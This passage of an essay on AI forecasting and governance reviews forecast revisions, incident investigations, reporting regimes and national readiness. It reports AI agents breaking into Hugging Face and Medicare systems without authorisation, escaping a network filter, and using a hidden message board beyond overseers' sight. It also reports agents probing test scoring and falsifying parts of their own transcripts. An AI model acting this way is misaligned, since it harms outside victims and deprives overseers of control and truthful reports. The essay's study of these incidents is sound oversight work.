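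Revisions can reveal the same problem before any question resolves. A forecaster who expects to move her date earlier next year ought to move it now, so a well-informed group's revisions should go in both directions. All three revisions in AI Impacts' surveys went earlier. Three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence by itself, but the total shift was 19 years over an eight-year period. The *AI 2027* team has moved its dates both ways. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that at the end of 2025 the team had pushed its dates back, with Kokotajlo's at around 2030. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his date for AI that companies would rather keep than all their human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

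In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two forecasting methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one based on revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers, and said they felt somewhat more confident. In November, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress at the company by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This surprised them, because even the most aggressive version of their model, less than three months old, had given it less than a 4% chance.

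How much should a result like that change someone's mind? Suppose a forecaster trusted such a model 80%, and gave the other 20% to some different account on which the speed-up had a 30% chance. After seeing the speed-up, she should trust the model only about 35%:

```
(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.30) = 0.35
```

This assumes that the speed-up is real. A somewhat smaller revision would also be defensible, given the doubts about METR's evidence. Lifland and colleagues made a large revision, and now think that an AI good enough to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

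In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thinks much of this updating came late, because the companies had already been describing their pace for months. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case instead of a serious possibility. He argues that a plan that fails if superintelligence takes longer is no better than one that assumes there is plenty of time.

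Scoring a forecast's assumptions separately makes it possible to keep the ones that held up, even if the predicted date looks wrong. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, known as Biological Anchors, separately estimated how much computing power general AI would need and how fast developers would get it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits it with foreseeing that computing power would drive progress, but considers its central date in the 2050s about twenty years too late. That judgment about the date relies on newer forecasts, since general AI on this definition hasn't arrived.

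### Whether benchmark forecasts bear on harm

A sceptic could accept all of this and reply that a benchmark score harms nobody. Todd's review partly supports this reply. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, although models far exceeded their forecasts in mathematics. Someone planning only for economic effects would have had little reason to change their plan.

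Benchmark forecasts affect when people prepare. LEAP's median expert expected models to do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. In May 2026, models could do 3.1-hour tasks at that success rate. That length would reach eight hours around September 2026 if it doubled every 89 days, and around the end of January 2027 if it doubled every 196. If the builders of a defence needed by then relied on the experts' forecast, they would finish about three years late. But the delay matters only if the skill contributes to some harm, which the forecasts don't show.

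Forecasting harm directly would be better if the forecasts could be scored, but the Brier score hardly distinguishes good forecasters from bad ones when events are rare. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance each year. A forecaster who says 1% can expect an average score of 0.00990, and one who says 0.1% can expect 0.00998. The second understates the danger tenfold, but it would take an extremely long record to show this.

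Some questions about harm will never produce a useful score. In AI Impacts' survey, researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Nothing that happened in that year could show which estimate was better. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on such long-term risks. Many of the questions needed for that resolve only in 2030, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

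For now, the practical approach is to forecast milestones that lead to a harm. The groups that forecast capabilities well may not forecast harms well, so their records on the two should be kept separate.

### Making forecasts useful for decisions

RAND's review describes forecasting of general AI as immature. It identifies a shortage of resolved forecasts against which to check calibration, and a lack of independent checks on the models that most influence policy. It also wants forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. (Language models from three frontier developers wrote most of the review's first draft, though the human researchers verified its facts and citations.)

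The review recommends stating in advance what should trigger a revision to a plan. Officials who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI systems can complete multiweek software projects by themselves, or if AI substantially automates over half of AI research. The second trigger may be close. If the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads kept rising by 25 points every six months, it would pass 50% in early 2027. But leading a project may not be the same as substantially automating it, and Anthropic is only one company. Triggers, like forecasts, therefore need rules for deciding whether they have been met.

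The review calls annual assessments too slow for the late 2020s. It proposes following several imperfect indicators in real time, including time horizons, scores on private benchmarks and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. Monitors should look for sudden breaks as well as extend trends. Decisions in different fields can also rely on different evidence. Security measures should respond to new capabilities, while help for workers can wait for observed changes in the labour market.

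AI forecasters could make such frequent updates practical. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup in September 2026 and that others placed second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) cautions that tournaments like this are closer to exhibitions than strict comparisons, though the Forecasting Research Institute found in July that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled people on its own benchmark. Most of these contests use questions that resolve within months, and nobody has shown that the same systems can forecast AI progress years ahead. A developer's model may also reflect the developer's own expectations.

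Officials mostly need to know how their own choices would change the risk, so RAND's review recommends *conditional* questions about what will happen under a particular policy. In the Delphi study of AI risks, which did something similar, experts thought that cost-effective safeguards would cut the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 to five, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). Having both numbers is more useful to a government than having only the first, but the world will follow only one of the two paths, so the forecast for the other can never be checked.

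Conditional forecasts can also mislead. Forecasters might think a serious accident is more likely in a year when developers agree to pause, either because they believe pausing causes accidents or because they believe developers pause after seeing something alarming. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this gap between conditional and causal questions as a known flaw. It adds that about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that a better measurement is still some months away. A government could avoid some of the confusion by asking what would happen if it chose the policy at random, or by asking forecasters to explain any difference between their forecasts with and without the policy.

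## Using incidents to test earlier foresight

Disasters are too rare to show who forecasts them well, but smaller incidents are common enough to learn from. Although incidents are lagging indicators, each one tests earlier preparation, because investigators can find out what people knew beforehand. They can ask:

- Had anyone named the hazard?
- Did a test cover it?
- Who noticed the incident first?
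- How long did detection and disclosure take?

If nobody named the hazard before the incident, the developer should search more widely for risks. If people named it and tested for it but missed it when it happened, the developer needs better monitoring. It is a bad sign if a victim notices the incident before the developer does, even when the damage is small.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, when they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is the source for the alert of 27 June.

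| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first message for other agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage; the repairs happen to wipe the message board |
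| 8 July | Agents set up a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack with its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI's staff saw the first signs about six weeks before the attack, so the main failure was how they handled the information. The leaders who responded to the July security incident didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. OpenAI has since tightened its rules so that staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the highest severity is false. That rule would probably have stopped the evaluation on 27 June, if the alert had counted as severe enough.

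Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Five days after the attack began, it reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI took nine days to find out that its own agents were responsible. It learned this when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026).

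People had partly anticipated the hazard. Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched an "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting. But the usual worry was criminals using AI agents, whereas this attack came from a developer's own safety testing. ExploitGym measured whether models could hack. OpenAI only later wrote a test of how likely they were to attack the systems around them while doing so.

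The test itself also contained a warning sign. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task. Developers already knew that models sometimes cheat when they can't succeed honestly, so somebody could have removed the apparently impossible tasks or watched them more closely.

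OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but they weren't running on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour.

### What the outside investigators could examine

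OpenAI also invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at the company between late July and mid-August and studied about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

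The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers would do little to stop an agent trying to learn how it will be scored. The investigators also evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them, so an agent's own log is not fully reliable.

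The investigation revealed less about OpenAI's foresight. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the earlier training incidents, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says it noted any important redactions. Readers therefore still have to rely on OpenAI's account of why staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June and whether the fixes will work.

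According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR would like later investigations to go further and establish what caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes address it. These investigations could take weeks or months, but faster, narrower ones could establish the basic facts first. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. The commenter argued that if developers refuse, the law should compel them to allow this after sufficiently severe incidents.

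That is probably the right aim for serious cases. While access remains voluntary, investigators have to consider whether harsh findings will discourage other developers from giving them access. METR says this concern affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

### The Medicare breach

The second case involved less damage and a much longer delay. During an internal test, an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines got into non-public files behind the statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The files held aggregate statistics and internal program information, and the government believes no personal data was exposed.

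Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Australian date in 2026 | Days since the breach | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent opens the files |
| 12 August | 54 | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date, after a review of past agent activity |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
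| 11 September | 84 | The agency's staff first see the email |
| 15 September | 88 | They confirm that the vulnerability is real |
| 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials know by this date |
| 24 September | 97 | The prime minister announces the breach |

(Some accounts put the delay in notifying the government at 84 days, because it was still 18 June in the United States when the breach happened. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) quoted the prime minister as dating it to 18 July, which would have made the delay a month shorter.)

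More than half of the 97 days passed before OpenAI noticed anything. The company then took another 29 days to tell the government, and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It emailed the government at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI could have sent a short provisional warning in August and the details later, once it had checked the facts.

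Australian government agencies never detected the intrusion, and KBIA reports that the official inquiry would examine why. The agencies also took a day and a half to read the email.

In one respect, this case is more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face. The agents in that attack were taking a hacking test, but this one was doing an ordinary research task and broke in after a refusal. A developer that isolates its models only during hacking tests would not have isolated this agent.

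### What other developers disclosed

Anthropic also disclosed, on 30 July, that its models had breached three organisations. The breaches went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). By late August, Meta had said that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, describes two further delays, one at Anthropic and one at Google.

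| Incident | Delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's breaches of three organisations | Three to four months before disclosure, for the earliest |
| An Anthropic model's fabricated tip to Philadelphia police | 72 days before detection |
| A breach by Google's Gemini in May | About four months before Google confirmed it |
| OpenAI's Medicare breach | 54 days before detection, 83 before notification |

These delays aren't strictly comparable, because some end when the developer noticed the incident and others when it told someone. The causes also differed. Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left its test machines with access to the live internet, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. Better-behaved models might have stopped, but checking the network connection would have been a simpler precaution.

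A later case suggests that disclosure delays of months are avoidable. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models live during tests, and that this had allowed it to tell New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, as reported in Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). One fast report doesn't prove that OpenAI now catches everything.

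### Near misses

A *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but didn't, can reveal the same weakness as an accident. The aviation industry learned this after a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington on 1 December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's crew.

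The US Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. It removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

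The message board that OpenAI's staff saw in late May was a near miss of this kind. With a similar system for AI, the staff could have reported it to a neutral collector, who could have warned other developers to check their test environments. Several of those developers also had incidents that spring and summer.

Collecting incident reports would be harder in AI than in aviation. There are thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity. Reports could also contain trade secrets or unfixed security flaws. The collector would have to keep most details confidential and publish only general lessons, which would be less useful to outside assessors.

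Australia is trying to combine protection for those who report incidents with punishment. Its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Piper Alderman, reports that these include exploring protections for people who report incidents and near misses. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that officials will also consider a new offence of failing to prevent AI misconduct, and that companies reporting on time should get some protection from penalties. Protection and punishment can work together if the protection is clear in advance, but if it is vague, a company's lawyers will probably advise it to report as little as possible.

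### Public databases and legal duties

Two public collections track AI incidents. Anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database, and editors review the submissions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news. California and the European Union require developers to report some incidents to officials.

| | Source of reports | Near misses | Time limit | What the public sees |
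|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions, mostly of news stories | Some | None | Accepted entries |
| OECD monitor | News stories | Yes, as "hazards" | None | All entries |
| California's SB-53 | Developers and the public | Hardly any | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yearly anonymised summaries, from 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models | Hardly any | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Little |

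The public collections are good for spotting patterns among known incidents, but they can only include incidents that someone has made public. Neither could have included the Medicare breach until about three months after it happened.

The legal duties could cover hidden incidents, but their definitions are narrow. Most of California's categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack might qualify because agents falsified some of their transcripts, but the Medicare breach probably wouldn't.

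Deadlines also help only after the developer has noticed an incident. A 15-day limit would have cut the Medicare delay from 83 days to 69, and the five-day limit that the EU's code sets for serious cybersecurity breaches would have cut it to 59. Getting below 54 days would have required better monitoring. Regulators should therefore ask when each incident occurred as well as when the company discovered it. Otherwise, a company that rarely looks for problems could still report everything it finds on time.

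### What a rising count means

TechRadar reports that between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents acting without authorisation during training or testing. The article's own count is more than 80. Such a difference can come partly from definitions, since one person might count the attack on Hugging Face as a single incident and another might count each system the agents entered. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, where participants called for common reporting formats and consistent terms.

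Even if the definition of an incident stays the same, a higher count could mean more incidents or better reporting. If 100 incidents happen each year, but developers detect and report 10% of them one year and 40% the next, the count rises from 10 to 40.

One way to separate the two is to compare independent lists. If developers find A incidents, outsiders find B, and M appear on both lists, a rough estimate of the true total is:

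```
estimated total = A × B / M
```

Suppose developers find 30 incidents, outsiders find 20, and 10 are on both lists. The estimated total is 60 (30 × 20 ÷ 10), of which 40 are known. The next year, developers find 45, outsiders find 40, and 30 are on both lists. The known total rises to 55, but the estimate is still 60 (45 × 40 ÷ 30), so the extra reports reflect better detection. The method assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. Serious incidents are more likely to appear on both lists, so the estimate will often be too low.

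Developers can do better by running the same monitor over old and new logs and dividing the number of incidents by the number of agent runs. Better reporting can't explain a rise in this rate. Counting incidents by the date they happened also helps, if people allow for recent ones nobody has found yet.

The 2026 evidence points to both better reporting and a real increase in misbehaviour. Many of the incidents that companies disclosed after July had happened between April and June, and companies found some only by searching their records. Anthropic, for example, reviewed hundreds of millions of records after the Hugging Face attack, according to Infobae. But when OpenAI ran its monitors over a training run that had contributed to the main model in the attack, it also found that severe forms of unauthorised communication had become more common as training went on. This finding comes from one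 run and doesn't show how fast such behaviour is spreading across the industry.

### Whether warning shots lead to action

A *warning shot* is an incident serious enough to reveal a danger but mild enough to leave time to respond. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, also called it that and added that it "might be the last one we get".

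There is some support for the hope that people who ignored forecasts will act once they see real harm. After the attack, OpenAI paused some training and began requiring monitors on all training and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. In Australia, the Medicare breach led to plans for compulsory reporting. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to tell the government immediately when a model goes rogue.

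But the earlier, milder warnings had little effect. OpenAI let the work continue after the sighting in May and the alert in June, which should have been the easiest times to act. The response also depends on who the victim is. The Medicare breach exposed data that the deputy prime minister called "not particularly sensitive", yet it did more to change Australian policy than the far larger attack on Hugging Face. The victim was a government, which was angry about how it found out. Someone who waits for a warning shot is therefore relying on the harm being small and on it happening to a victim who can prompt a response.

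Corrective action can also be too narrow. OpenAI had already strengthened its controls when the agent got around a network filter in September. OpenAI caught the agent and stopped the run, which is an improvement, but the stronger controls had not prevented a new escape. OpenAI could publish how quickly it expects to detect the next unauthorised action and how quickly it expects to tell those affected. Outsiders could then compare those times with what happens.

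## Assessing whether governments and society are ready

A quick warning from a developer helps only if somebody outside the company can act on it. When OpenAI emailed an Australian agency about the Medicare breach, staff took a day and a half to see the message. The delay did little harm because the breach was already 12 weeks old, but it could have been serious during an attack.

Developers also control only their own models. A company can train its model to refuse to help with a biological weapon, but it can't stockpile medicines, protect a water utility's network or stop a less careful competitor from releasing a similar model a year later. Governments and other organisations have to do those jobs, many of which take longer than training a new model.

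### Turning anticipatory governance into questions

The OECD's 2024 framework for anticipatory governance is a guide to managing new technologies before their effects are clear. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) applies the framework's five elements to AI, and each element suggests something an outsider can check.

| Element | What it asks of a government | A question to check |
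|---|---|---|
| Guiding values | Agree on principles and build them into every stage of development | Which decision came out differently because of a published principle? |
| Strategic intelligence | Look for early signs of change and explore possible futures | Did the last warning reach someone who could act on it? |
| Stakeholder engagement | Involve the people a policy will affect | What did officials change after consulting them? |
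| Agile regulation | Adapt rules as evidence comes in | When did new evidence last change a rule, and how long did that take? |
| International co-operation | Share evidence and make rules compatible | Has a warning from one country led another to act? |

The questions are about effects because the activities are easy to set up. In a *regulatory sandbox*, for instance, a regulator waives some rules for a company, typically for about six months, so that the company can test a new product and the regulator can learn whether the rules need changing. Opening a sandbox is weak evidence of agility, while changing a rule because of the results is much stronger evidence. The timing of consultation also matters. *How anticipatory governance can lead to AI policies*, a summary on the OECD's website, recommends involving people while they can still influence what happens next.

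Perset and colleagues illustrate the five elements mostly with the OECD's own projects. One of its expert groups identified 21 possible benefits of AI, 38 possible risks and 66 possible policy responses. The risks include institutions failing to keep up with AI. This work is a useful start, but it doesn't show that any government has prepared for any of the risks.

### Measuring how exposed a country is

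A model that can help with hacking is less dangerous in a country whose computers are well defended. Tests of the model alone can't measure this difference, so *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the country as well. It sorts the indicators into three categories, shown here with examples for chemical and biological attacks.

| Category | What it covers | Examples of indicators |
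|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm | Hospital beds per person, infant mortality, crowding, active extremist groups, available weapons materials and expertise |
| Coping capacity | Means of absorbing an attack and recovering from it | Emergency plans, disease surveillance, stockpiles of treatments, trained responders |
| Adaptive capacity | Policies that reduce the risk over the medium and long term | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA, protection of the health system, public preparedness |

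Disaster researchers sometimes add *transformative capacity*, the ability to change a system fundamentally. Gandhi and colleagues include it under adaptive capacity, with examples such as using AI to detect outbreaks. They acknowledge that vulnerability and coping capacity overlap. For example, a shortage of hospital beds could reasonably count under either.

The difference between coping and adaptive capacity matters when a government decides what to build. Suppose AI triples the number of attempted biological attacks. If DNA screening stops two-thirds of the attempts, the same number go ahead as before. If the government instead buys enough medicine to halve the deaths from each attack, total deaths are still 1.5 times as high as before.

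Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia and found the results hard to interpret, because they had no baseline for adequate readiness. Many of their sources were international rankings, which can make a poor safeguard look good. One index ranked Australia second in the world for its oversight of risky biological research, with a score of 50%, although the country didn't require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Another put it in the top tier for cybersecurity in 2024, when only 15% of government entities met the required practices.

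A scenario can supply the missing baseline. Australia had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 4.6. At Australia's rate, a city of a million would have 2,500 beds. If 90% were occupied and an attack left 2,000 people needing a bed, 1,750 would go without. At the OECD average and the same occupancy, 1,540 would. The city would be badly unprepared in both cases, which can't be seen from the comparison with other countries.

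The framework could also help developers decide how strict their safeguards should be in each country. I would be cautious about that use.

Someone who misuses an AI model may harm people in another country. A hacker in a well-prepared country can attack a badly prepared one, and a contagious disease can cross any border, so the least prepared countries may matter most when a developer sets its safeguards.

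### Counting institutions

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in Beijing in November, covers many more countries, 24 in all. Its researchers looked for public evidence of each country's readiness as of 31 August and answered 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They used the answers to place each country in one of five tiers on each of 22 broader indicators, grouped into six areas. They treated the top two tiers as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements".

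| Area | Ratings in the top two tiers | Most common strength (countries out of 24) | Rarest strength (countries out of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting standards (16) | Resources and ability to implement policy (7) |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Spotting and monitoring risks (16) | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
| Co-operation and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies (14) | Cross-border warnings and exercises (7) |
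| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure (10) | Incident reporting (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research (11) | Controls on deployment (5) |
| Accountability | 27% | Rules for AI agents (about 8) | Data, supply chains and open models (5) |

High-income countries did best overall. The other two income groups did about equally well, but the poorest group included only Egypt, Ethiopia and India, too few to support a general conclusion. The researchers published no overall country scores and warned against treating the results as a ranking.

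Governments probably do find it easier to write standards and join committees than to control AI systems or respond when they fail, but the table's scoring rules exaggerate the difference. To reach the second tier for standards, a country needs a national AI standard (which can be a copy of an international one), a seat on an international committee and one further item, such as a published plan. Nobody has to have followed the standard. For controls on deployment, a regulator must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since the start of 2024. Some of the gap between 16 countries and five therefore arises because a country can meet the criteria for standards with documents and a committee seat, while the criterion for deployment controls requires a regulator to have acted.

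This pattern has exceptions. For laws, more than half of the countries reached the top two tiers, which require at least an investigation or a regulatory meeting about a specific AI product.

Requiring action also has a drawback, because a country that has never needed to suspend an AI system can't earn the rating. The emergency response indicator avoids this problem by accepting a drill in place of a real incident. About 40% of countries reached its top two tiers.

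Even a record of action shows only that something happened at least once. None of the 130 questions covers how quickly anyone responded. One covers records that a system recovered or that someone verified the fixes, but a country can reach the top tier for emergency response without them. A country can reach the second tier for incident reporting with a reporting channel, a legal duty to report and one incident that officials handled, yet still leave the next warning unread for a week. An inexpensive check would be to send each agency a realistic test warning and time how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to act.

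Relying on public information makes some ratings too low and others too high. A government's secret plan for an AI emergency is not counted. Safety reports by a country's companies can raise its rating, so the ratings partly reflect which countries have large AI developers.

### Measuring policy delay

*Policy delay* is the time between a government taking up a problem and its response taking effect. In Illinois, a senator introduced Senate Bill 315 in committee on 13 May 2026, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The governor signed it on 6 July. The law requires the largest frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year, a first in the United States, but Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) notes that the audits don't start until 2028.

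Lawmakers and the governor took 54 days, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2028, 544 days after it was signed, or about ten times as long. Anthropic estimated in June that time horizons were doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, they would grow about 22-fold between the signing and the effective date. The first audit could come as late as the end of 2028. CBS News reports that lawmakers had postponed the effective date from 2027, which added a year, or three doublings at the estimated rate.

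The Illinois law requires no audits of models released before 2028. From January 2027, though, developers may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their own frameworks, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). The delay won't make the audits out of date, since auditors will examine whatever the companies are doing in 2028. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have no national standards to apply, and the delay gives somebody time to write them.

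Other laws have comparable delays. The last column assumes one doubling every four months.

| Law | Approval | When it takes effect | Delay | Growth in time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force August 2024 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement powers from August 2026 | 24 months until enforcement | 64-fold |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | January 2027 | About 12 months | About 8-fold |
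| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Most duties from January 2028 | About 18 months | About 22-fold |

In the EU, developers of general-purpose models had legal duties for a year before the European Commission could enforce them. A regulator may also not use the powers it has, so an assessor should record when it first demands information or imposes a fine. The dates when duties begin can also change. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The change took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of those duties were due to begin.

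New York's main duties begin sooner than those in Illinois, but its law is weaker on audits. WTOP's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) explains that New York requires only one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply. A year later, the developer's models could be very different. The Illinois law also requires developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use, which a rule that applied only when models were released would miss.

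The longer a policy takes to come into force, the earlier a warning has to come. Illinois will have taken 598 days to get from committee to the start of its audit requirement. A capability that doubles every four months grows about 30-fold in that time, so a warning would have to come when the capability was at about 3% of the dangerous level. Tests will rarely be that sensitive. A new law will usually come too late, so a government that wants to respond to developers' warnings needs some powers it can use immediately.

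### Who watches and who has to respond

Public monitoring bodies can give governments more time by finding evidence sooner. Their usefulness depends largely on how quickly they report and whether anyone has to respond.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which is backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, began as a yearly publication. Nine months after the first edition, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) announced an interim update. Since the start of that year, the best score on FrontierMath had risen from about 10% to 25%, and the length of software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours. Interim updates make the evidence more current, but no government has to say how it will respond to them or to the UN's scientific panel on AI, which released a preliminary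 report in July 2026.

Government institutes can be faster because they sometimes test a model before its release. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before release but did not publish its results until 28 September 2026, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. In 29.2% of runs with its hacking safeguards switched off, Astra carried out a simulated attack that nobody had requested, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). OpenAI may have known the result much earlier than the public. The institute has no power to stop a release.

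A direct line between governments could carry a warning within hours. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The announcement shows only that the two governments want to talk. Better evidence of readiness would be an agreed list of what each side must report, a deadline for replying, and a joint exercise to check that the right people answer.

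*Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), by the 2021–2025 head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, proposes a weekly "AI risks council". Technical leaders from AI companies would meet intelligence and security officials to examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities. They would work out the most dangerous plausible explanation for these and what to do if it were true. They would send their assessment to a single White House official, who could order more tests, convene an emergency response or alert the president. The former CISA head argues that the council needs no new agency or law, and that a similar CISA programme showed that competing companies will share security information.

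The article supports the idea with disasters that people had foreseen, including the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Challenger explosion and the Fukushima meltdown. These examples include only warnings that were followed by disaster, so they don't show how many similar warnings were not. A council that looks for the worst plausible explanation every week would raise many false alarms, so it should usually recommend another test.

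Also, the council could examine only what companies brought to it. OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the security incident in July didn't know about the board, so they could not have told a council. Companies would need rules about which sightings staff must pass on. Because the assessments would be classified, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the meetings changed any decisions. The government could help by publishing how many tests and emergency responses the official ordered each year.

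## Checking what the evidence rests on and who can verify it

A government that receives a warning has to decide how much to trust it. Much of what is known about frontier models comes from the companies that build them, and the remaining evidence varies widely in how easily outsiders can check it. The table groups several of the proposals discussed so far by their main kind of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | Proposals that rely on it | What it can support |
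|---|---|---|
| Public measurement | Thresholds stated as time horizons | Trends in models that outsiders can test |
| Developers' own figures | A limit on log-perplexity | Claims about unreleased models, if the developer reports fully |
| Outside review with restricted publication | Anthropic's doubled-pace threshold | A conclusion, if readers trust the assessor |
| Expert judgement | Canary graphs, models of cyberattacks | Which steps to watch and where specialists disagree |
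| Analogy with other industries | Safety cases, key risk indicators | Which procedures to try first |

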